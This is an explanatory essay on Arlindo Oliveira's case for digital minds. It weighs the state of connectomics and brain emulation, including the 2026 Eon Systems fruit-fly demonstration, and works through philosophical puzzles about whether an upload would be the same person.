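# Arlindo Oliveira on Mind Uploading and Whole Brain Emulation

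## Why does Oliveira think a mind could run on a computer?

Arlindo Oliveira is a Portuguese computer scientist who researches machine learning and computational biology (the use of algorithms to study living things). He was born in 1963 in Negage, in what was then Portuguese Angola. He studied engineering at Instituto Superior Técnico (Técnico) in Lisbon and received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994. He directed the research institute INESC-ID from 2000 to 2009, was president of Técnico from 2012 to 2019, and is now president of INESC, a Portuguese research organisation.

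Oliveira (2017) makes the case for minds on computers over the twelve chapters of *The Digital Mind*, a book for general readers, and the order of the chapters is important to the case. The first two cover the pace of technology. The next three cover computing, from Maxwell's work on electromagnetism through Alan Turing's universal machine to machine learning. Two more cover cells, evolution and the meeting of biology with computation, and another two cover how brains work and how scientists image and model them. Oliveira doesn't turn to what besides a brain might have a mind until the tenth chapter, "Brains, minds, and machines". The last two chapters are about consequences and speculation. Before readers reach the brain, they have learned about the computer as a device that can compute anything computable, and about evolution as a long-running algorithm. Anyone who has accepted both ideas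 is well on the way to accepting the brain as another machine. The publisher's blurb for The MIT Press Podcast's *The Digital Mind* (2023) similarly describes computers, cells and brains as all "in one way or another, information-processing devices".

### Emulation, uploading and the connectome

Oliveira calls any mind that runs on a computer a digital mind, whether engineers designed it or derived it from a brain. In the abstract of his April 2017 talk (NOVA LINCS, *Digital Minds*, 2021), he allows for digital minds "either artificial or natural".

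The word "emulation" comes from computing. Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a sceptical blog post, gives the example of an old arcade game running on a modern PC, which imitates the machine the game was written for. Whole brain emulation applies the idea to one particular brain. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning the brain's structure in detail and building software faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Much of the idea's appeal is that one would not necessarily have to understand the brain in order to copy it.

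Mind uploading is the use of whole brain emulation to continue or copy a particular person's mind on a computer. *Aspects of Mind Uploading* (Häggström, 2021) similarly defines it as a hypothetical technology for transferring human minds to computer hardware. The resulting mind is called an upload. Oliveira, like many people, uses "whole brain emulation" and "mind uploading" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. Emulating a mouse brain would be a major achievement in whole brain emulation, but it would not upload a person's mind. Emulating a human brain would still leave open whether the upload is the same person who was scanned.

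A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 1986, biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Emulating a nervous system also requires knowing how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, which a connectome doesn't show.

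### Three routes to a digital mind

In the tenth chapter Oliveira considers three ways of arriving at a digital mind.

- Synthetic intelligence: engineers design a system to do intelligent things, by whatever method works. Machine learning belongs here, and so do today's language models. Any resemblance to a brain is optional.
- Neuromorphic systems: engineers borrow the brain's general design, for instance circuits that behave like networks of neurons, without copying anybody's brain in particular.
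- Whole brain emulation: engineers copy one actual brain, with whatever memories and habits its wiring holds.

These three routes are easy to confuse. Lisa Bellantoni's 2017 review of *The Digital Mind*, for example, treats them as one when it describes neuromorphic systems as "synthetic digital intelligences capable of whole brain emulation". Success on one route is weak evidence about another. A very capable synthetic AI is some reason to think that intelligence doesn't need neurons, but almost no reason to think that anyone could copy your brain, and it would not carry over any of your memories. The routes also require different knowledge. Someone designing a synthetic AI has to work out how to produce intelligence, while someone emulating a brain hopes to need only knowledge of how its parts behave and connect.

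### The argument

Bellantoni gives a compact account of Oliveira's reasoning. Filled in from his own chapter abstracts, it comes to this:

1. Brains are physical systems.
2. What makes something a mind is the way it processes information.
3. Materials other than brain tissue can carry out the same processing.
4. So no principle of physics or biology rules out running a mind on a computer, and that includes an emulation of an actual brain.

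The claim that brains are physical is mostly empirical, and it is the safest claim in the argument. Oliveira devotes his eighth chapter to how neurons send and receive electrical signals, to some of the experiments that revealed this, and to Hebb's rule, a process that strengthens connections between neurons and helps to form memories. But the claim is also partly philosophical. A dualist, who thinks the mind is something over and above the brain, can accept all of these findings, so the argument needs the stronger claim that nothing mental ever differs unless something physical differs too.

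The claim that information processing makes a mind is philosophical. Hardly anyone disputes that brains process information, but thermostats process information too. Oliveira concludes his chapter on machine intelligence by calling the brain "a very sophisticated statistical machine" aimed at improving its owner's chances of survival, and he has not changed his view since. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira addresses machine learning, AI and societal change on "Despolariza"* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "the human brain is also a statistical machine". These statements describe what a brain does, but they don't yet show that a mind depends on nothing else about the brain.

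Functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind, fills the gap. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. A belief, for example, is a state that perception tends to cause, that serves as a premise in reasoning, and that combines with desires to produce action. This description doesn't mention neurons, so a state in a silicon machine that played the same role would also be a belief. Accepting functionalism about the whole mind leads naturally to substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on how information is processed and not on the material that processes it.

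The claim that other materials can do the processing is a mixture. Its theoretical support is the Church–Turing thesis, with which Oliveira closes his chapter on the universal machine: a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described, can compute anything that can be computed. To see how this bears on brains, write *s* for the state of a brain at one moment and *x* for the signals arriving from the senses. The brain's next state and its output to the muscles, *y*, then depend on these:

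*s*(next) = *f*(*s*, *x*) and *y* = *g*(*s*)

If a computer can calculate *f* and *g* closely enough, a program that starts from the right *s* will pass through matching states and send out matching signals. (Both rules can include an element of chance, which a computer can imitate.) The Church–Turing thesis is about what machines can compute and does not guarantee that everything in nature is computable, so whether *f* is computable for real neurons is an empirical question. The evidence so far is encouraging, since researchers already simulate sections of brain tissue, as Oliveira describes in his ninth chapter. However, this does not show that a whole brain can be simulated.

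Oliveira's conclusion that a mind could run on a computer does not include a date. According to Bellantoni, Oliveira sees three main obstacles: computing power, energy and researchers' poor understanding of the brain. He considers the first two purely technical, and thinks adequate computing power is perhaps several decades away. The third may be the tighter constraint. All three affect when uploading could happen and how much it would cost. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), agrees that no law of physics prevents uploading, but thinks it "may be centuries" before anyone works out the details. Someone could therefore accept all of Oliveira's premises and still expect no uploading in the lifetime of anyone now living. Some supporters of the idea are also less sure than Oliveira that it is possible. Sandberg's *Monte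 Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) describes whole brain emulation as "possibly not even feasible in theory".

Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira launches a book on digital minds* reports that Oliveira also believes digital minds will come into existence, and quotes him as saying "Many years from now they may be our descendants". The four steps alone support only the claim that digital minds could exist. To argue that they will, he also needs his early chapters on exponential growth in technology, and somebody has to want a digital mind enough to build one. His prediction isn't specifically about uploading, since a digital mind from any of the three routes would make it true.

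### Is a simulated mind a mind?

A critic can accept that a computer could simulate a brain down to the last detail and still deny that the machine would have a mind. A computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a model of a storm gets nothing wet. On this view, a simulated brain is likewise only a very good description of a mind.

For some processes, though, simulating them is the same as carrying them out. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really does add them and get 42, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Sugar is a substance with a particular chemistry, whereas addition and chess are patterns of steps, so anything that goes through the steps has added the numbers or played the game. The dispute is therefore about whether a mind is more like sugar or more like addition.

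Functionalists answer that a simulated mind would be a real mind, just as a simulated sum is a real sum. They usually cite the philosopher David Chalmers. According to a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Chalmers sees no reason to doubt that a functional duplicate of a human brain would be conscious, unless one supposes that biological material has some magic power of conferring consciousness. The functionalist reply is most convincing for abilities. An emulation connected to cameras and a voice would answer real questions about a real room, and it would be odd to insist that its answers were only simulated. The reply is weaker for feelings. Pain may have the role of making creatures avoid damage, but it also hurts, and it isn't obvious that filling the role is enough to produce the hurting. The remark about magic is also a little hasty, because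 a process can depend on a particular material without any magic, as photosynthesis depends on chlorophyll or something chemically like it.

Critics of substrate independence need to explain which physical feature matters and why. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that consciousness depends on dissipative processes, ones that use up energy, in a specific physical system, and that it is so deeply embedded in those conditions that no abstract copy could reconstruct it. If so, substrate independence is false for consciousness, whatever a copy might be able to do. But a running computer uses up energy too, so Wang still has to show that the brain's way of doing so is special, which is the original point of dispute.

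### How much of the brain would an emulation need?

Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, begins *Everything and More* (2022) by granting that the mind is physical and that the Church–Turing thesis is true, to give emulation its best chance. He then asks which properties of a brain a copy would have to include, that is, what goes into *s* in the notation above.

Mandelbaum argues that the connectome isn't enough to emulate a mind, largely because of neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons behave. If the wiring were enough, emulation would be a huge engineering project with a clear end point, but a wiring diagram leaves out both neuromodulators and hormones. Neuromodulators can switch an entire circuit on or off, or turn a neuron that fires steadily into one that fires in bursts, and in *C. elegans* every neuron and every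 synapse is subject to them. A pill can put someone to sleep or bring on hallucinations within the hour, probably without changing a single connection, so the same connectome can evidently go with quite different states of mind.

Mandelbaum sees two options. One is to remain a functionalist but place the important functions below the level of the neuron, in its chemistry or even further down. This is compatible with substrate independence and with Oliveira's conclusion, but a copy would need more detail. If it had to be accurate molecule for molecule, Mandelbaum thinks the project would be unworkable even in the medium to far term, and possibly beyond what computers can handle.

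The other is what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory of consciousness, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block. On this theory, the brain's particular hardware, with its interplay between electrical and chemical signals, is essential to experience. This one does contradict Oliveira. If it is true, a computer might reason, but running the brain's processing in silicon would not reproduce the brain's experience.

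Block's main evidence starts with an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. After the letters vanish, a cue picks out one row, and people can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters from the whole display. They seem to have seen all twelve letters but had access to only a few. Block thinks this is a problem for the leading functionalist accounts. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a state is conscious when it is available to reasoning, speech and other mental processes, but most of the letters seem to have been conscious without being available.

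Mandelbaum notes that other researchers interpret the result differently. Even if Block's interpretation is right, it would show that consciousness isn't the same thing as availability for report, but it wouldn't show that consciousness requires neurons. The cue works on any row, so something in the brain must hold all twelve letters for a moment. A functionalist can describe a brief memory store like this, and an engineer can build one. Mandelbaum himself claims only that the biological theory hasn't been ruled out.

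He also argues that an upload might lack motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires, and without desires perhaps no beliefs either. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that no one knew how to direct. Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as the brain it came from. An employer could therefore hire and train one like anybody else, without learning whether its motives were "real". Hanson also says that people who discuss emulation have taken the need for detail below the neuron for granted for over three decades.

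A commenter under the post objected that Hanson had answered a different argument, and the commenter seems to be right. Mandelbaum is talking about a copy of the connectome alone, which might well behave differently from the original. (One of his examples is an energetic person whose copy turns out to be a "sickly sloth".) Hanson is talking about a copy that works, and under the definition used here, a whole brain emulation has to do what the brain does. So most of Mandelbaum's evidence counts against emulating a brain from its wiring diagram alone, and supporters of emulation now largely concede that point. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Linssen and Koene, who work at a foundation that promotes the technology, include ion concentrations and receptor densities in their description of the brain's state, and still think an emulation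 is plausible.

That leaves the biological theory as the main threat to Oliveira's premises, and no one has established or refuted it. Mandelbaum doesn't call uploading impossible, and his reason for doubt applies much more to experience than to intelligence. So Oliveira's argument is much stronger for machine intelligence than for machine experience.

### Minds unlike ours

In Bellantoni's summary of Oliveira's view, a machine would count as a digital mind, and possibly as a person with moral rights, if people dealing with it could not broadly tell its information processing from human thought. This is a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. Oliveira notes that the usual versions of the test use humans as the standard, and he expects digital minds to have subjective experiences radically different from ours. Bellantoni adds that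 their ways of processing information may become as mysterious as our own as digital minds learn to teach themselves.

A test that rewards resemblance to humans is in tension with Oliveira's expectation of strange minds, because it will fail them for being strange. He can consistently say that the material doesn't matter and predict that machines will have different experiences, so long as the difference comes from the processing. A synthetic mind that learned in its own way, with senses no animal has, would process information differently from a person, and a functionalist should expect its experience to differ accordingly. But if an emulation does what the original brain does, and gets similar signals from a body or a good substitute, then by Oliveira's own premises its experience should start out much like that of the person whose brain it copies. His prediction of alien experience therefore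 fits the synthetic and neuromorphic routes far better than it fits uploading.

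## How far is neuroscience from emulating a human brain?

Of Oliveira's three obstacles (computing power, energy and poor understanding of the brain), only the first has a rough timescale, perhaps several decades. According to Bellantoni's review, Oliveira also predicts brain-inspired systems "soon", but those belong to the neuromorphic route and wouldn't copy anyone's brain. Oliveira's abstract for the chapter on the three routes gives no dates for them.

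The usual proposal, scan-and-copy, is to record a brain's structure and build the emulation from that record. This requires a map of the brain, knowledge of how its parts behave, and a computer that can run the emulation.

### Mapping a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how connectomics works:

1. Fix the tissue. Researchers perfuse the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place as the animal dies.
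2. Slice it. They remove the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick.
3. Photograph every section with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, so each pixel can cover only 10 to 20 nanometres.
4. Trace the neurons. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one to the next. An axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, so even a tiny error rate is enough to lose it.
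5. Correct the tracing by hand. Proofreaders look for places where the software has cut one neuron in two or joined two together. For a single large neuron in a mouse's cortex, correcting just the local branches of the axon takes about 40 hours.

Anything lost in the first step cannot be recovered, which matters to anyone hoping to be uploaded after death. Nectome, an American start-up, proposed to preserve customers' brains chemically for possible future uploading. In April 2018, MIT announced it was ending a research contract with the company. MIT said neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method preserves all the kinds of biomolecules involved in memory and the mind. A preserved brain might look perfect under an electron microscope and still lack some of these molecules, because electron microscopy records very little about them.

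The largest complete map so far is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain announced it in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, after a decade of work. The table compares it with other maps and with the human brain, using totals from Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*.

| What was mapped | Neurons | Connections | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | 300 | about 5,000 | Complete, pieced together from several worms |
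| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | about 140,000 | about 50 million | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,000 | 125 million | Complete |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | Traced by software, about 1,700 axons corrected by hand |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex (2024) | about 16,000 | 150 million | Traced by software, 104 neurons corrected by hand at release |
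| Human, whole brain | 86 billion | about 100 trillion | None |

The largest complete map grew about 550-fold in 40 years, and a human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly. At the average pace since 1986, a human connectome would be about 80 years away, but that average is a poor guide because nearly all of the growth has come since 2019, when software began doing most of the tracing.

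Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by around 2030, which would bring the total for a human brain under $100 billion. Much depends on automating the proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that speed, proofreading would take about 15,000 hours for a cubic millimetre and 18 billion hours for a human brain. Photographing a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes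 working in parallel.

### How big a computer?

The human sample in the table came from an epilepsy operation. It measured about 1.05 cubic millimetres and produced 1.4 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the same images for a whole brain would come to:

1.4 ÷ 1.05 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.6 million petabytes, or 1.6 zettabytes

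Zanichelli and colleagues start from the pixel size instead and get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. Researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. The same compression would reduce 1.6 zettabytes to about 12,500 petabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold.

Running the emulation is a separate problem. In the simplest kind of model, most of the work happens when a neuron fires and the computer has to update each synapse (a connection between two neurons) that receives the signal. So, roughly:

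operations per second = synapses × firings per second × operations per update

Emulating 100 trillion synapses would take 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second if neurons fire four times a second and each synaptic update takes ten operations. Four firings a second is the top of the usual resting range in recordings from human patients. Ten operations per update is a guess, suited to a very crude model of a synapse. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than 400 times as many.

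However, most simulation software updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not a neuron has fired, which raises the requirement to 10¹⁹, or about six El Capitans. That is still within the theoretical peak of the largest AI clusters. Zanichelli and colleagues put xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 chips, above 10²⁰, though at lower numerical precision.

These figures all assume that a synapse is simple. An emulation that has to track the chemistry inside each neuron would need far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. El Capitan is over a thousand times faster than the low end requires and more than 500 billion times too slow for the high end. Whether today's computers are fast enough depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows yet.

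Memory and the links between chips also limit emulation. If each synapse needs only one 32-bit number, 100 trillion synapses take up 400 terabytes, so El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory can hold about 13 numbers per synapse. The chips also have to send each other data on which neurons have fired, and the links between them have improved much more slowly than the chips. Processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of the links has grown by a factor of 1.4. Over a decade, that is about a 240-fold increase for processing and a 5-fold increase for the links.

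Even so, researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The model did not reproduce any particular person's brain, because the team estimated its wiring from brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres across. But computers can now run simple models at this scale. For such models, the first of Oliveira's obstacles has shrunk dramatically since 2017, and "several decades" now looks too pessimistic.

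Energy is harder to judge. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and El Capitan on about 30 million. At El Capitan's efficiency, the 4 × 10¹⁵ model would draw about 70 kilowatts, as much as 3,500 brains. The version that updates every synapse constantly would draw about 170 megawatts, which would take a power station. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $7 an hour for the first and $17,000 for the second. Energy probably wouldn't prevent a first emulation, but its cost could determine whether more than a handful of people could ever afford to run one. Chips that compute only when a neuron fires would help. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, has room for 128 billion synapses, so a human brain would need almost 800 Hala Points.

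### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A map of a brain may not be enough to emulate it. Forty years after biologists published the worm's connectome, no one has faithfully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl but can't reproduce how a real one follows smells or learns. A single modern graphics chip could run the whole nervous system, so a lack of computing power can't be the reason.

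One problem is that signals don't always follow the wiring. Randi and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one by one and recorded how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often went where the connectome didn't predict. Much of the difference came from chemicals that neurons release outside their synapses. This is direct evidence for Mandelbaum's point about neuromodulators, from the simplest nervous system anyone has mapped.

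Electron microscope images also leave a modeller guessing about several other things:

- Strength. The images show that a synapse exists and how big it is, but not which receptors it has, and these help to determine how strongly it acts.
- The neuron's own character. Two neurons of the same shape can respond differently to the same input if they have different ion channels, the pores that let electrical charge in and out.
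- Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of them influence signalling, but nobody knows how much of this an emulation would need.
- Learning rules. A map is a snapshot, and the rules by which experience strengthens, weakens or removes connections aren't in it.

Neither of the two model designs that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs includes long-term changes to synapses. A person whose brain was emulated with either design might keep their old memories but could not form new ones.

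The obvious remedy is to record a living brain and adjust the model until it behaves the same way, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80 percent of the neurons in larval zebrafish, which are transparent, and about half in the worm. Both are too slow to catch every firing. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain at the level of single neurons will never be possible. Matching a model to partial recordings is also risky, because quite different synapse settings can produce the same activity.

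The remaining option is to infer a human brain's activity from its structure. Researchers would study small animals in which they can measure both, learn how structure predicts activity, and then apply that rule to a human brain map. They now have some of the data. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of the same zebrafish brain. They also report a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome with other evidence to model how one of the fish's circuits learns.

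The hope of copying a brain without understanding it is only partly justified. Researchers don't need a theory of how a brain produces a decision, but they do need to know which features of a neuron matter and how to measure them in dead tissue. So Oliveira's third obstacle is now smaller for flies and fish but has hardly changed for humans.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fruit fly?

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claims to have emulated a fly's complete brain in a simulated body. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fly. In its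 announcement, Eon Systems (2026) looked ahead to human uploads that "should feel like you", free from illness and death.

Two days later came a much more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The demonstration joins a published model of the fly's brain to a published model of its body, and every 15 milliseconds the program goes round a loop:

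1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out the response. It has about 140,000 neurons, each of which simply adds up its inputs, leaks a little charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering, for example, and another controls forward speed.
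4. Separate controllers turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model chooses when to walk and where to turn, while the controllers coordinate the legs. Engineers had trained the controllers to imitate the way real flies walk. The team set many of the links by hand, such as how sharply the fly turns for a given rate of firing. The demonstration uses only a few of a real fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. A second model, of the fly's visual system, feeds into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls the visual model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

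The Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards brain emulation, denies that this was an upload. It argues that a body with walking and grooming built in can make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random generator. The virtual world is so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Reaching the food is therefore weak evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain. To show that it does, Eon would have to compare the model's activity with recordings from real flies' brains.

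The objection about the body is right about the walking, which doesn't depend on the connectome, but a little too strong about the rest. The path from a taste of sugar to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts does run through the mapped wiring, and the brain model had already reproduced feeding and grooming responses before anyone gave it a body. A fairly simple control would be to scramble the connections, leave the body unchanged, and see whether the fly still finds its food and eats. That would help settle how much the wiring contributes, but Eon's account doesn't mention such a test.

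Carboncopies' other, more damaging objection is that this is "a generic model, not an upload". An upload has to preserve something about a particular individual, and this model contains no memories that anyone could trace to the fly whose brain was mapped. Eon doesn't really dispute this. It describes the simulated fly as a research and demonstration platform, and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. (Philip Shiu, who worked on both the brain model and the demonstration, owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.) The model is useful engineering, but in the terms used here it isn't yet a whole brain emulation of a fly.

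### How long might it take?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away", and Asimov Press also expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades. These forecasts come from people who are enthusiastic about the work, and all of them depend on the fly stage, which nobody has yet passed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment could change the pace considerably.

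In 2017, Oliveira also expected roughly "a few decades", but for a different reason. He was waiting for faster computers, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data. The chip industry would make faster chips anyway, but no comparable industry is paying to map brains. The forecasts also assume that structure, perhaps with some molecular labels added, will predict how a neuron behaves. If it does in flies and fish, a human emulation becomes mostly a question of money and machinery. If it doesn't, researchers can't record a living human brain in full instead, and emulation could take much longer than a few decades.

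## Would an upload be the same person?

Suppose neuroscientists solve these problems and can emulate a human brain. A scanner records the brain of a woman called Clara without harming it, and she goes home to her husband. The next morning the upload wakes in a computer with all her memories up to the scan, including her wedding and buying her house. It asks to go home, and both Clara and the upload claim the house and the marriage.

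Their dispute is easier to settle if we ask separately whether the upload is conscious, whether it is Clara, and how the law and other people should treat it. The upload might be conscious without being Clara, just as an identical twin would be. Even if it feels nothing, a court could let it own property, as companies do. If it can suffer, hurting it is wrong whoever it is. Häggström also treats consciousness, identity and the effects on society as separate questions. The paper *My Brain, my Mind, and I* finds little reason to think that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, and even less to think it would be the same self.

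A faithful emulation of Clara will insist that it is conscious and that it is Clara, whether or not either is true, because Clara would say both. Asking the upload therefore won't help settle either question.

### What Oliveira says

Oliveira's view on consciousness is clearer than his views on the other two questions. He expects digital minds to have experiences, though unlike ours, and the contents list of *The Digital Mind* shows ten pages on "The Riddle of Consciousness". In *The Coming Consensus on AI Consciousness* (2025), a post on his Digital Minds blog, he predicts that society will come to accept that AI can, at least in principle, be conscious. He gives two main reasons. First, neuroscience has encouraged functionalist theories of consciousness, and engineers could build the functions these theories point to, such as attention and modelling the world, into a machine. Second, many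 people already think language models could be conscious because the models behave like humans.

Only the functions are evidence about whether machines are conscious. The surveys help explain why opinion might shift, but opinion could shift even if no machine felt anything. An upload would have all the relevant functions, because the brain it copies has them. So if these theories are right, the case for consciousness is at least as strong for an upload as for a designed AI.

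Oliveira's book has five pages headed "Originals, Copies, and Duplicates" and four headed "Time Travel, Backups, and Rollbacks", so he clearly saw that identity was a problem. But neither Bellantoni's review nor the publisher's description reports any view of his on whether an upload would be the person scanned.

His other public remarks suggest different answers. Técnico Lisboa's *In the Media* lists a 2019 article by Oliveira for a magazine published by the retailer Jerónimo Martins. It is probably *Artificial General Intelligence and Whole Brain Emulation*, which predicts that emulation would lead to "a kind of virtual immortality" and calls the prospect unsettling. Emulation could make Clara immortal only if the upload were Clara. But the headline of a 2018 interview with Oliveira on the same list calls digital minds "a sort of insurance for the human race", and he has said they may be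 our descendants. Descendants could preserve the species even if uploading saved no individual from death.

Oliveira raises questions about how to treat digital minds, but the published accounts don't report his answers. Bellantoni writes that Oliveira asks whether we would credit such minds with personality or agency, and whether refusing to call them persons would make us redefine the word. According to the publisher's description, Oliveira also asks whether they will be "our partners, or our rivals". The book has three pages on civil rights.

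### Clara walks out of the scanner

Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological-continuity account, a later person is Clara if overlapping chains of memory, character and intention connect that person to Clara, and the earlier states caused the later ones in the right way. On the bodily or brain account, a later person is Clara if that person has Clara's living body or brain.

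The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. He thought relation R mattered even where it didn't make anyone the same person. The table applies these views to Clara's harmless scan and two other versions of her story.

| | Harmless scan | Scan destroys her brain | Neurons replaced one by one |
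|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Both the woman and the upload qualify as Clara | The upload is Clara | Clara survives |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Neither is Clara | The upload is Clara, if there is only one | Clara survives |
| Same body or brain | The woman is Clara | Clara is dead | Disputed |
| Parfit: who has what matters? | Both | The upload | The person with the new neurons |

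The simple view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person leads to a contradiction if the scan leaves Clara unharmed. The woman who goes home and the upload would both be the Clara who was scanned, so they would have to be the same person as each other. But the woman is in her kitchen and the upload is in a data centre, and they are already thinking different things. So at most one of them is Clara.

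Olson explains in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that the usual solution is to say psychological continuity is enough only when it doesn't branch. This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that Clara would cease to exist because of a harmless scan. The person who gets up afterwards would feel perfectly well, but neither she nor anyone else would be Clara. Olson adds that Martians might be secretly scanning his brain and running a copy right now. If so, he could cease to exist mid-sentence, and the new man who finished the sentence wouldn't notice the change.

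A defender can use the body as a tiebreaker and say the woman is Clara because she has Clara's body as well as her memories. That is surely the right answer about who went home. But Olson asks why matter should decide who Clara is when the scan is harmless, if she could survive a destructive scan without any of her original matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted something like this result. On his view, a person continues as whichever later candidate is closest to the original, provided it is close enough, so who you are can depend on who else exists.

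The bodily account avoids these difficulties. The woman is Clara, and the upload is someone new who remembers Clara's life.

Parfit's view oddly implies that, before the scan, Clara should care about both futures, because each contains someone with relation R to her. Olson tests this by imagining kidnappers who will scan your brain and then torture either the person with your body or the upload, and who let you choose which. If relation R were all that mattered, you should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, even if he were completely selfish, and most people would probably choose the same. He admits that he isn't very confident, though. Nobody has ever had to care about a copy, so our instincts may be badly suited to the case.

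### The scan destroys her brain

Now suppose the scanner destroys Clara's brain as it records it, so only the upload remains. On the psychological account, Clara has survived and her husband is still married, but on the bodily account she has died, he is a widower, and the upload is a new person with her memories. Parfit's view is most attractive here. He would say that once we know the upload remembers Clara's life, loves the same people and plans to finish what she started, there is no further fact worth worrying about.

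Then a technician loads the same scan into a second computer. Neither upload has Clara's body, and both start from the same file, so whatever made one of them Clara would make the other Clara too. But they can't both be Clara, because then they would be the same person as each other. It seems to follow that neither is Clara, although each came from the process that was supposed to save her.

Olson concludes that if running the process twice doesn't move Clara into a computer, running it once doesn't either. This assumes that what happens in one computer can't affect who is in another. Supporters of the non-branching rule deny this, but backups are a problem for them. Suppose the clinic keeps the file and starts another upload ten years later. Either the existing upload then stops being Clara, or the rule needs a clause giving priority to whichever upload woke first, which is a strange thing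 for survival to depend on.

Even a single upload raises what Olson calls the duplication problem. He imagines that two societies own scans of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back to attract tourists. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with their scans, so nothing in the procedure could make the Austrian result Wittgenstein and the British one a copy.

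### Could Clara be information?

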